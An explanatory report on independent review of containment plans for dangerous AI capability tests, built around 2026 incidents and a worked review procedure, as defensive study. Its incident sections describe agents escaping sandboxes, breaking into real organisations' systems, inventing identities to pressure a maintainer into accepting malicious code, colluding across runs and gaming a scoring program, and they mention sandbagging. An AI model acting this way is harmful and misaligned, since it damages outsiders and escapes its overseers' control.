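# Independent review of high-risk AI evaluation plans before testing starts

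## High-risk AI evaluations and the plans that contain them

A high-risk AI evaluation is a test of an AI system where the test itself could harm people or systems outside it. Companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), public institutes and specialised contractors run these tests to learn what a model could do on its own or in an attacker's hands before the public gets access to it. The evaluation team, which designs and runs the test, writes a containment plan that states what the system may access, how the team will isolate, monitor and stop it, and who is responsible. In a pre-test review, people outside the team examine this plan and the environment the team has built from it before the test starts.

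### Why the tests exist and why they are dangerous

Developers use the results of high-risk evaluations to decide on safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, an internal team usually checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as substantial help with building biological or chemical weapons. If it has, the developer must add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities leaves it with too few safeguards, so testers try to measure the most a model can do.

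This aim explains the unusual test conditions. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave the models in its cyber tests open access to the internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). These are filters, separate from the model, that block dangerous requests or actions. With the filters running, testers measure the model and the filters together, and learn little about what an attacker who got around the filters could do.

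Switching off the classifier does not remove the model's own training, so the model may still refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes also giving outside experts a "helpful-only" model, which the company had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. A reader of a containment plan needs to know which version the team will use, because the helpful-only model lacks the training to refuse that the other version keeps.

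The other source of danger is that the model under test is usually an agent, meaning that it is connected to tools, such as a command line, and acts over many steps. An unfiltered agent can carry out dangerous actions that an unfiltered chatbot can only describe to a tester. A cyber test also gives the agent an incentive to do so, because it can score only by breaking into something.

In its November 2026 guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, treats cyber testing as higher-risk when the agent has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or when the testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. A cyber test in which the agent can run code therefore counts as higher-risk even with every safeguard in place. This definition is broad, but anyone can check in advance whether a test meets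 it, whereas deciding whether a test "could harm outsiders" takes the judgement that a review is supposed to supply.

### A cyber-range test from prompt to score

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build as a target for attack exercises. The agent works on the range from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that executes its actions. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

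A run starts with a task prompt from the evaluation team, which might tell the agent to find a protected file on one machine in the range and report its contents. Inspect, the open-source framework that AISI uses for such tests, passes the prompt to the model. The model returns a command, such as a scan for machines that accept connections. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends each command into it. The output goes back to the model, which chooses its next command. Over many such steps, the agent may find a weak password, use it to reach a second machine, discover that it lacks a tool and download one. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of time or steps, and a scoring program compares the answer with the correct one.

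If the scoring program checks only the answer, an agent that stole it gets the same mark as one that solved the exercise. Nobody approves each command, either. In the testing behind its incident report, AISI put seven models through 122 runs on two ranges, and at that volume people depend on the limits they set beforehand.

AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can break out into the machine that runs the sandbox) and network (which external systems it can contact). Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents acted against real people and organisations through the internet connection that the team had deliberately given them, without escaping the sandbox.

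### The parts of a containment plan

No authority has set a standard form for the plan, and its name and length vary. A few recent documents, which overlap a good deal, indicate what it contains. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of research on such agents and their containment, Siddik (2026) derives a short protocol for cyber evaluations from the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. In October 2026 three American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating "super intelligence", their term for highly capable AI (summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). Combining these documents with the Australian guidance gives a plan with eight parts.

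- Purpose: the question that the test should answer, and why a less dangerous test would not answer it. Since its incident AISI expects its teams to justify internet access actively; before, access had been the default in its cyber ranges.
- Scope: the systems, accounts and actions that the agent is authorised to touch or take. Siddik would have the team record the permitted targets and bind the agent's tools and credentials to them, so that a password for the range opens nothing else.
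- Access rights: every tool, account and key that the agent holds. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. The American agencies add single-use infrastructure.
- Network rules: the permitted routes for outbound traffic, which is network traffic that leaves the test environment. The American practices call for a strict allowlist (the agent can contact the listed destinations and no others) and a monitored gateway through which all permitted traffic passes.
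- Monitoring: the monitors, meaning the programs or people that watch runs and can flag or block actions, together with the logs that the team will keep. According to National Law Review, the agencies want monitoring of the model, the surrounding software, the host machine and the network, with the logs out of the agent's reach.
- Stop conditions: events, fixed in advance, that end or pause a run. A connection to an address off the allowlist is an obvious candidate. A less obvious one is the failure of a monitor, which the American practices include, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.
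- Named owners: who looks after each control, who answers an alarm at night, and who holds stop authority, the right to halt the test or forbid its start. Where a laboratory and a contractor share a test, Siddik asks them to divide these responsibilities beforehand.
- Notification of outsiders: whom the team will tell, and how fast, if the agent touches something that is not part of the test. The American agencies include third parties whose systems the agent used on the way to its final target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice that Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports, wants operators to make it easy for others to recognise where an agent's activity comes from. A stranger who sees the traffic then knows whom to call.

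The evidence that a plan with these parts prevents harm is weak so far. Siddik bases his protocol on two preliminary accounts by companies involved in the incidents, and he says he does not claim that any single control would have prevented either case. All three documents appeared within months of the same incidents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Each item on the list is, however, concrete enough for an outsider to check.

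A reviewer can check an evaluation by reading a description of it or by testing the environment itself. In a live check, the reviewer tests the built environment, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. Siddik recounts that in the runs Anthropic reviewed, the prompt described an offline simulation while the environment had live internet access, so anyone who had read only the prompt would have believed the test was sealed.

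Some teams may also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The plan lists the controls, and the safety case explains why they are sufficient. Its main claim might be that no agent in this environment can contact a machine outside the range, supported by the firewall settings, the results of live checks and the assumptions behind both. The Frontier Model Forum discusses such arguments for claims about models and warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The same warning applies to claims about containment. A record of past runs without an escape is weak support if nobody was looking for one, or if the next model is more capable than the last.

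### Who is outside the evaluation team

Whether someone counts as an outsider depends on the test. AISI could serve as the outside public body for a company's test, but when AISI runs the evaluation, its testers are the evaluation team. The possible reviewers fall roughly into four groups.

The nearest possible reviewer is another department of the same organisation. AISI's Security Team, which noticed the suspicious traffic in July 2026, is separate from the team that ran the evaluation, although both answer to the same institute. A second possibility is a contractor, but only one with no part in the test, since a firm that built or operates the range counts as part of the evaluation team. A third is a peer evaluator, an organisation that runs similar tests, such as the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Peers know the work well, but for the same reason they may share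 the field's habits. AISI notes that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice in the field.

Public bodies make up the fourth group. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the National Cyber Security Centre supported AISI in rebuilding its test security after the incident. An adviser who helps design controls then has a stake in them, so such support does not count as a review. The four groups differ considerably in how free they are to reject a plan.

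Approval by senior management does not count as outside review, because the people who give it are accountable for the test and want its results. AISI says its senior responsible owners and technical leads make sandboxing decisions together, case by case. Under the American practices, a run could start only if senior leadership were satisfied with the risk. But according to The Vanguard USA, the same American document also recommends that organisations work with independent external auditors and evaluators to assess their control, monitoring and incident detection protocols.

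### Model evaluation, company audit and incident investigation

Writers on AI safety use "external testing", "third-party assessment" and "audit" loosely, and they often don't treat pre-test review as a separate activity. The four activities differ in what people examine and when.

| Activity | What people examine | When | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-test review | The containment plan and built environment of a particular test | Before the first run | Could this test harm outsiders, and could the team stop it? |
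| Model evaluation | The model's capabilities and safeguards | During and after the runs | What can the model do? |
| Company audit | An organisation's rules, controls and conduct | At intervals | Does the company do what it has promised or what the law demands? |
| Incident investigation | The logs, transcripts and decisions behind one event | After harm or a near miss | What happened, and why? |

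Pre-test review is hardest to distinguish from model evaluation. OpenAI lists three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. All three concern the model and the company's claims about it. Methodology review comes closest to pre-test review, since the Frontier Model Forum considers it most valuable early, while the testers can still change the design. But a methodology reviewer checks whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or just puzzle-solving, and may well recommend making the exercise more realistic. Open internet access makes it more realistic but also makes the agent harder to contain, so a design can pass methodology review and still fail pre-test review.

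Outside evaluators can also create the danger. OpenAI gave organisations that test for cyber and biological risks access to models without safety mitigations. The outside organisation is the evaluation team for those tests, so someone else has to review its plan. The organisation's independence from OpenAI does not protect a bystander whose server its agent reaches.

An auditor may find that a company has a sound procedure for isolating its tests without establishing whether a particular test range has an open route to the internet. But if an auditor has recently examined infrastructure that many tests share, a reviewer can concentrate on what is new. Legislators treat some of these activities as separate duties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government's proposals of November 2026 would require companies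 to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. That list does not include outside review of a containment plan as a separate item.

Investigators know what went wrong. Australia's cross-agency Rapid Review, which made 18 recommendations, began with a known event, an OpenAI agent's infiltration of a government health website. The independent review of AISI's incident that METR and AISI were planning would likewise start from recorded runs. A pre-test reviewer has no event to work back from and must think of routes that no agent has yet taken. Reviewers can, however, use investigators' findings in the next review. One suggestion in the American practices, as summarized by National Law Review, is to replay the recorded course of an incident before restarting the agents, to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

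### Biological and autonomy tests

Most of the public evidence comes from cyber tests, but the same question applies to other evaluations. When AISI described its first test suites in 2024, it listed chemical and biological misuse and autonomous agents as well as cyber-attacks.

AISI reports that it increasingly runs autonomy evaluations in which the agent's task is to escape from a sandbox. An agent that succeeds has broken the first barrier, so the team needs a second one behind it. A reviewer would mainly examine the second barrier.

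Biological tests have so far mostly involved text. The experts OpenAI invited worked through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice. The hazard in such tests is largely in the model's answers, so the containment plan would cover who may read the transcripts and where the team stores them. That changes once an agent can order materials or operate laboratory equipment. The American agencies already list unauthorised financial transactions and manipulation of physical machinery among the incidents operators should prepare for.

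## What went wrong in the 2026 evaluations, and what a prior review could have found

Between January and July 2026, agents under test broke into real outside systems, or tried to, in three settings. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet, but they found a way to reach it. Irregular, a security company that runs cyber evaluations for several AI developers, held exercises on internet-connected machines that it and its clients believed were offline. AISI's was the only case in which a reviewer would have learned from the written plan that the agents could freely reach the internet.

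### AISI: internet access by design

AISI's test began on 25 July and compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI later found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. One agent also left accounts and files in public with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did so. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

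On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no dedicated monitor watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes, including the difficulty of the task and an error in the prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The error explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions also went outside the range. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the open internet. AISI intended the edge of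 the range to be the boundary, but its network controls did not enforce it.

### OpenAI: a barrier that the agents defeated

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To let them install software, the company ran an internal service that fetched packages from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August describe how agents used this service to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

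- 8–26 May: In training runs, agents that lacked files for their tasks began leaving notes for one another on the package service. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at about that time.
- 26–27 June: Agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym, which asks them to turn software flaws into working attacks, gained administrator rights over the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
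- 4–7 July: Heavy agent activity knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- 8–13 July: Agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.
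- 13–19 July: Agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.
- 19–21 July: A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the runs. The next day it connected them with the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 21 July it disclosed its involvement.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, while OpenAI's agents were still active, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

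According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents, all supposed to work alone, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and METR counts 700 that joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours and spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI's account agrees, and adds that its version of the scoring program did not make the check that the agents were trying to satisfy. The agents had read about that check in the public description of ExploitGym. Because OpenAI's version did not make it, the attack on Hugging Face did not raise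 their scores.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. It blames the escape on a chain of previously unknown flaws in the package service, but it also names weaknesses in how it had set up the evaluation. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. Based on its own retrospective test, it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the company says it improved the monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what had happened.

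There is least independent evidence for May and June, the period that matters most to a reviewer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the warnings that OpenAI missed before then, but these are known mainly from the company's own account. OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence against itself, so the warnings it lists are probably real, but there may have been others.

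### Irregular: a connection nobody knew about

Irregular's exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts described a simulation without internet access. In late July, Anthropic learned that this was wrong when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs of outside contact. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

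Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes two of the incidents in detail. In the first, the fictional target company shared its name with a real internet domain. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and entered its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise and stopped after concluding that they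 were real.

Anthropic's search had missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while assembling material for METR. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to exit the task. When it couldn't exit, it looked for other ways to finish and attacked a stranger's machine. Anthropic then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

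Other developers' models had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website, again because a fictional target shared the name of a real domain. OpenAI says that Irregular has also reported related incidents at other laboratories in the same testing environment. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reports a case involving Google's Gemini, based on statements that Google and Irregular gave to Reuters and The Guardian. In May, according to the paper, Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during an Irregular evaluation, once with a guessed password and twice with credentials it had found in public. Google says that Gemini stopped each time. Raftari treats the details as provisional because he had no technical report from Google.

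Anthropic has explained the open connection in two ways. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* quotes the company as blaming a "misunderstanding" between it and Irregular, while Help Net Security quotes it as blaming a misconfiguration that neither party knew about. A reviewer may catch a misunderstanding by having both organisations sign the same description of the network, but a wrong setting on a machine that everyone describes correctly shows up only when somebody tests the machine.

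### How far the models' behaviour was to blame

In July Anthropic presented its incidents as close to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September it had revised that view, and it now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript, changing the evidence the model saw about whether the internet was real. Stronger hints that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

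The other two models studied in depth gave mixed results. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model stopped, but it continued in most re-runs, so stopping may have been luck. In OpenAI's case, some agents refused to take part in what others were doing, but the attack went ahead without them.

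A reviewer could not have learned this from Anthropic's earlier tests. The company says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because it had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within its scope. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply to real situations. METR is separately investigating the four incidents, with agreed access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period concerned. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project.

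Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is its most useful finding for test design, because it implies that a containment plan could have prevented the incidents without predicting the models' reasoning.

### Which failures a reviewer could have found

Each incident involved several failures, some of which a reviewer could have found more easily than others. In the table, "written plan" includes attachments a reviewer could reasonably ask for, such as task prompts, target lists and earlier results.

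| Failure | Setting | Where a reviewer could have found it | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access without limits on destinations | AISI | Written plan | The network rules |
| No monitor suited to the agents' behaviour during the runs | AISI, OpenAI | Written plan | The list of monitors |
| No rules on which outside systems were off limits, or on using the internet | AISI, Irregular | Written plan | The task prompt |
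| Many tasks that no model had solved | OpenAI | Written plan | Earlier results |
| A package service that many runs shared and that could itself reach the internet | OpenAI | Written plan | A diagram of the network |
| Earlier escapes and alerts in the same environment | OpenAI | Written plan for the restart of 7 July | Incident records |
| A fictional target with the name of a real domain | Irregular | Written plan | A search for each target's name |
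| A live connection in an environment described as offline | Irregular | Live check | An attempt to reach an outside address |
| A prompt that made the task look impossible | AISI | Live check | A trial solution by the intended route |
| No working exit from a broken task | Irregular | Live check | An attempt to abort |
| Unknown flaws in the package service | OpenAI | Neither | OpenAI's own tests had missed them |
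| Cooperation between agents in separate runs | OpenAI, AISI | Neither, when it first appeared | OpenAI's internal records, from late May |
| Deception of real people, and attacks despite signs that the targets were real | AISI, Irregular | Neither | Earlier model tests had given no clear warning |

Seven of the thirteen failures were visible in the written plans. That count overstates what a prior review would have caught, because a reviewer can notice a feature and not object to it. The fair test is whether a competent reviewer, with the knowledge of the time, would have asked for a change.

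### Would reviewers have objected at the time?

AISI's open internet access is the hardest case for prior review. AISI had weighed the risk for earlier models and accepted it, and in June a peer evaluator with the same habits would probably have accepted it too.

By 25 July there were reasons to think again. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached Hugging Face, and AISI reported in a post that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's news by immediately searching its own records. But a reviewer could also have drawn the wrong lesson from that news, that evaluators should strengthen their sandboxes, because OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier. AISI's sandbox held throughout. The message board used by OpenAI's agents might have prompted a question about contact between runs, but it did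 not become public until OpenAI presented it at a security conference on 5 August.

Comparing AISI's own evaluation plans would have revealed more than any outside news. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a reviewer who read several of the plans would have seen that the cyber test, the one most likely to produce an attack, had the least restricted network. The reviewer could have asked why without foreseeing fake identities or malicious code. The same comparison would have worked at OpenAI, which ran its reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Both organisations already used the missing control elsewhere, so a reviewer could have objected to its absence without the benefit of hindsight.

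A prior review would probably have approved OpenAI's package service. The company had introduced it to keep sandboxes from contacting public software sites directly, so it looked like a precaution. A careful reviewer might have asked what would happen if an agent took control of the service, since so many runs depended on it. That is a normal question in network security, but asking it would not have revealed the specific flaws.

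The unsolved tasks fall somewhere in between. According to Siddik, the best published result on ExploitGym was 157 working attacks out of 898, so anyone could have predicted that most attempts would fail. Evaluators want tasks that are too hard for current models so that they can measure the next ones. So before the summer of 2026, a reviewer would more likely have seen the low scores as a sign of a good test than as a hazard.

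An outside review at OpenAI would have had its best chance of finding the problems just before the restart on 7 July. By then agents had reached the internet, taken over the package service and caused an outage, and responders had linked this activity to the evaluation that was about to resume. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was, although people elsewhere in the company had seen it. An outsider who asked for every alert from that environment since May could have connected these events. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A single review before the first run would have come too early to use any of this evidence, which is a reason to treat a restart after an incident as a new test.

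The case for a live check of Irregular's environment depends least on hindsight. A person at a command line inside the sandbox could have tested the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. The test would have taken minutes and required no theory of how models behave. Agents reached the internet from Irregular's exercises in January and again in May, so the fault either lasted for months or came back. A developer that found it in January could have warned the others.

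Even so, a successful check shows only that the environment was closed at the time. According to OpenAI's technical report, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap, and Raftari concludes that evaluators must verify the boundary while the agent is running. Irregular's past record would not have helped a reviewer either. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic knew of no agent that had left one of these exercises, although the January incident was already in its transcripts.

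## How a review runs, from the submitted plan to the decision

No settled procedure exists for reviewing an AI evaluation before it starts. Most of the parts exist separately, in nuclear engineering, in the outside review of AI safety cases and in proposals that researchers wrote after the 2026 incidents. A review that combines them begins with deciding whether a test needs a full review. The evaluation team then submits a file, and the reviewers read it and check the test environment the team has built. They approve the test, approve it with conditions or refuse it. An approval lapses after a set time, or earlier if something important changes.

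### A hypothetical cyber-range test

Suppose a company wants to measure how well a new model can break into a simulated corporate network. It plans 40 parallel runs lasting 72 hours, with the misuse classifiers off and no internet access, and it expects each agent to take about 200 actions an hour. The agents would take about 8,000 actions an hour, or 576,000 in total. A person who spent ten seconds on each action would need 1,600 hours to read them all, so reviewers can only approve limits on what the agents may do. If the team builds all 40 sandboxes from one template, a wrong setting in the template will affect every sandbox.

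### Which tests need a full review

The Australian definition of a higher-risk cyber test includes any test of an agent that can execute code. It covers both the hypothetical test and an exercise with a weak model on a disconnected laptop. Reviewers who gave all such tests the same attention would soon run out of time for the dangerous ones.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in deciding how rigorous a safety case for a Google DeepMind model should be. They took three factors from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how often the system would be in a position to cause it, and how well people could control it. In an AI test, the model's capability, the state of its filters, its network access and the number of parallel runs all bear on these factors, and a team knows all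 four early.

The risk of a run going out of scope can depend heavily on the model. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of theirs. AISI says it was too slow to reconsider allowing open internet access as models became more capable. Running a more capable model should therefore count as a new test, even on a range that has been used before.

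Switching off the filters removes a layer of protection, so safety depends more on the environment. Network reach is harder to judge, because the team may be wrong about it. A sorting rule based on the team's description would have treated Irregular's exercises as offline and given them only a light check. A claim of "no internet access" therefore cannot excuse the hypothetical test from review, and reviewers need to test that claim more than any other.

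Raftari would require special approval for parallel agents and for large reasoning budgets (the computation a model may use for reasoning), since both let agents search more widely and persist for longer. He gives no threshold, and there is no evidence yet on which to base one. A cautious rule would ignore the exact number of runs and require a full review whenever the classifiers are off and one wrong setting could connect an agent to outside systems. The hypothetical test would need a full review under this rule, while tests that don't meet both conditions could be approved with a checklist.

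### The file and its safety case

The main document in the file is the containment plan, with attachments such as task prompts, a network diagram and incident records. Raftari adds an authorisation record that ties the approval to an exact model version, a duration, a computing budget and the names of the people responsible. Without these details, nobody could later tell whether the test that ran was the one the reviewers had approved.

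The file should also contain a safety case. For the hypothetical test, its main claim might be that no traffic from the 40 sandboxes can reach a machine outside the range during the 72 hours, even if an agent gains administrator rights inside its sandbox. The team would have to show that the agents cannot control the firewall and that no service the sandboxes share has its own route to the internet.

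The review by Barrett and colleagues is the best available evidence on what outsiders can do with such a document. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own position and surroundings. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

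The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. It separates a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a particular step, and the case succeeds only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The team also independently identified possible routes to severe harm, compared them with DeepMind's, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

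Many of the problems the reviewers found concerned scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory attached to it. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had published it as research.

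The reviewers also disputed the argument's first step, that severe harm requires stealth, by citing two accidents that involved none. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In both cases the damage came through a privileged route that ordinary controls failed to guard. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so their objection rests mainly on the CrowdStrike example, which is enough to show that severe harm can occur without stealth.

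On the second step, the reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

These results deserve somewhat less weight because Barrett and colleagues held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, which it may never have been meant to support. They also had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and a chance to comment on the draft, and some of the documents they lacked may exist inside the company. Still, a reviewer cannot approve a claim without being able to tell what it covers, whatever the reason.

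A containment case should be easier to review than DeepMind's, because it concerns what the environment permits, and a reviewer can inspect a firewall more directly than a model's abilities. But almost the same questions about scope apply. In the hypothetical test, does "no internet access" allow for a package service that fetches software from outside, as OpenAI's did? Does the claim cover the machines that host the sandboxes? Who else uses the network during those 72 hours, and can they change its settings? The third counter-case is relevant to that last question, because its reviewers argue that testing a product is never enough without evidence about how the organisation works. Checking the firewall once is not enough if an engineer can later open it without telling the evaluation team.

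### Reading the file

Barrett and colleagues each read the safety case alone before discussing it, to avoid settling too early on one person's view. They recommend that reviewers also form their own opinion of the risks and the weakest parts before seeing the developer's. For a containment plan, reviewers would use the network diagram to list the ways out of the environment before reading the team's list. They would then ask the team about any route that appears only on the reviewers' list.

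Many of the problems that the reviewers later worked out in detail had already come up as initial doubts on the first reading, at least when they pooled their notes. The more experienced reviewers found more of them. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. Reviewers of a containment plan could likewise return an incomplete file within days and start the detailed work only when the team that submitted it has filled the gaps.

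During the detailed reading, reviewers look for faults in the plan's reasoning as well as in its controls. The Frontier Model Forum lists several faults that are common in safety arguments, including selective use of evidence and conclusions that depend on unvalidated assumptions. A containment plan has the second fault if it describes a range as offline and the only evidence is a task prompt that describes it the same way.

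### The live check and the limits of rehearsal

A live check is needed because documents show only how the team intended to build the environment. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about reviews of safety arguments in general. Raftari's framework has the most detailed proposal for a live check, a cycle of five stages (anticipate, constrain, verify, observe and intervene, learn and reauthorise). At each stage, the team must produce evidence to justify going on to the next.

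The pre-run validation belongs to the verify stage. The team confirms that each task has a solution, searches for real systems that share a name with a fictional target, tests the network routes and credentials, and has a separate agent look for unintended ways out. Raftari derived his framework from the 2026 incidents, so the first three checks correspond closely to failures at AISI and Irregular. He calls the framework conceptual and says that nobody has validated it empirically. It relies mainly on named owners within the participating organisations to sign the risk case and test the boundary before a run, so a pre-test review by outsiders would be an addition to it.

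AISI has tried something like the last check on its own systems. In April 2026 it described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In early July AISI described using frontier models to search the platform for misconfigurations. Neither exercise was likely to lead anyone to question the cyber range's open internet access, because AISI had chosen it deliberately. A live check finds differences between the plan and the environment, so a bad plan passes if the team has implemented it correctly.

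A team might prefer a rehearsal, running a few agents before the full test. Suppose the company in the example rehearses with 20 runs, each as likely to misbehave as a run in AISI's test, where 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) did. The chance that none of the 20 runs misbehaves is (1 − 10/122)^20, or about 18%, even though a full test of 40 runs would on average contain about three that misbehave. To get that chance below 5%, the team would need 36 rehearsal runs, nearly as many as in the full test.

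The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but AISI's were not, since later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public. When runs influence one another, misbehaviour tends to cluster, so at the same average rate the chance of a clean rehearsal rises above 18%. The chance also depends heavily on the model. It would be about 1% at Mythos 5's rate of 9 runs in 43, but 56% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1 in 35. None of these rates is a forecast for the hypothetical test, because AISI's agents had open internet access.

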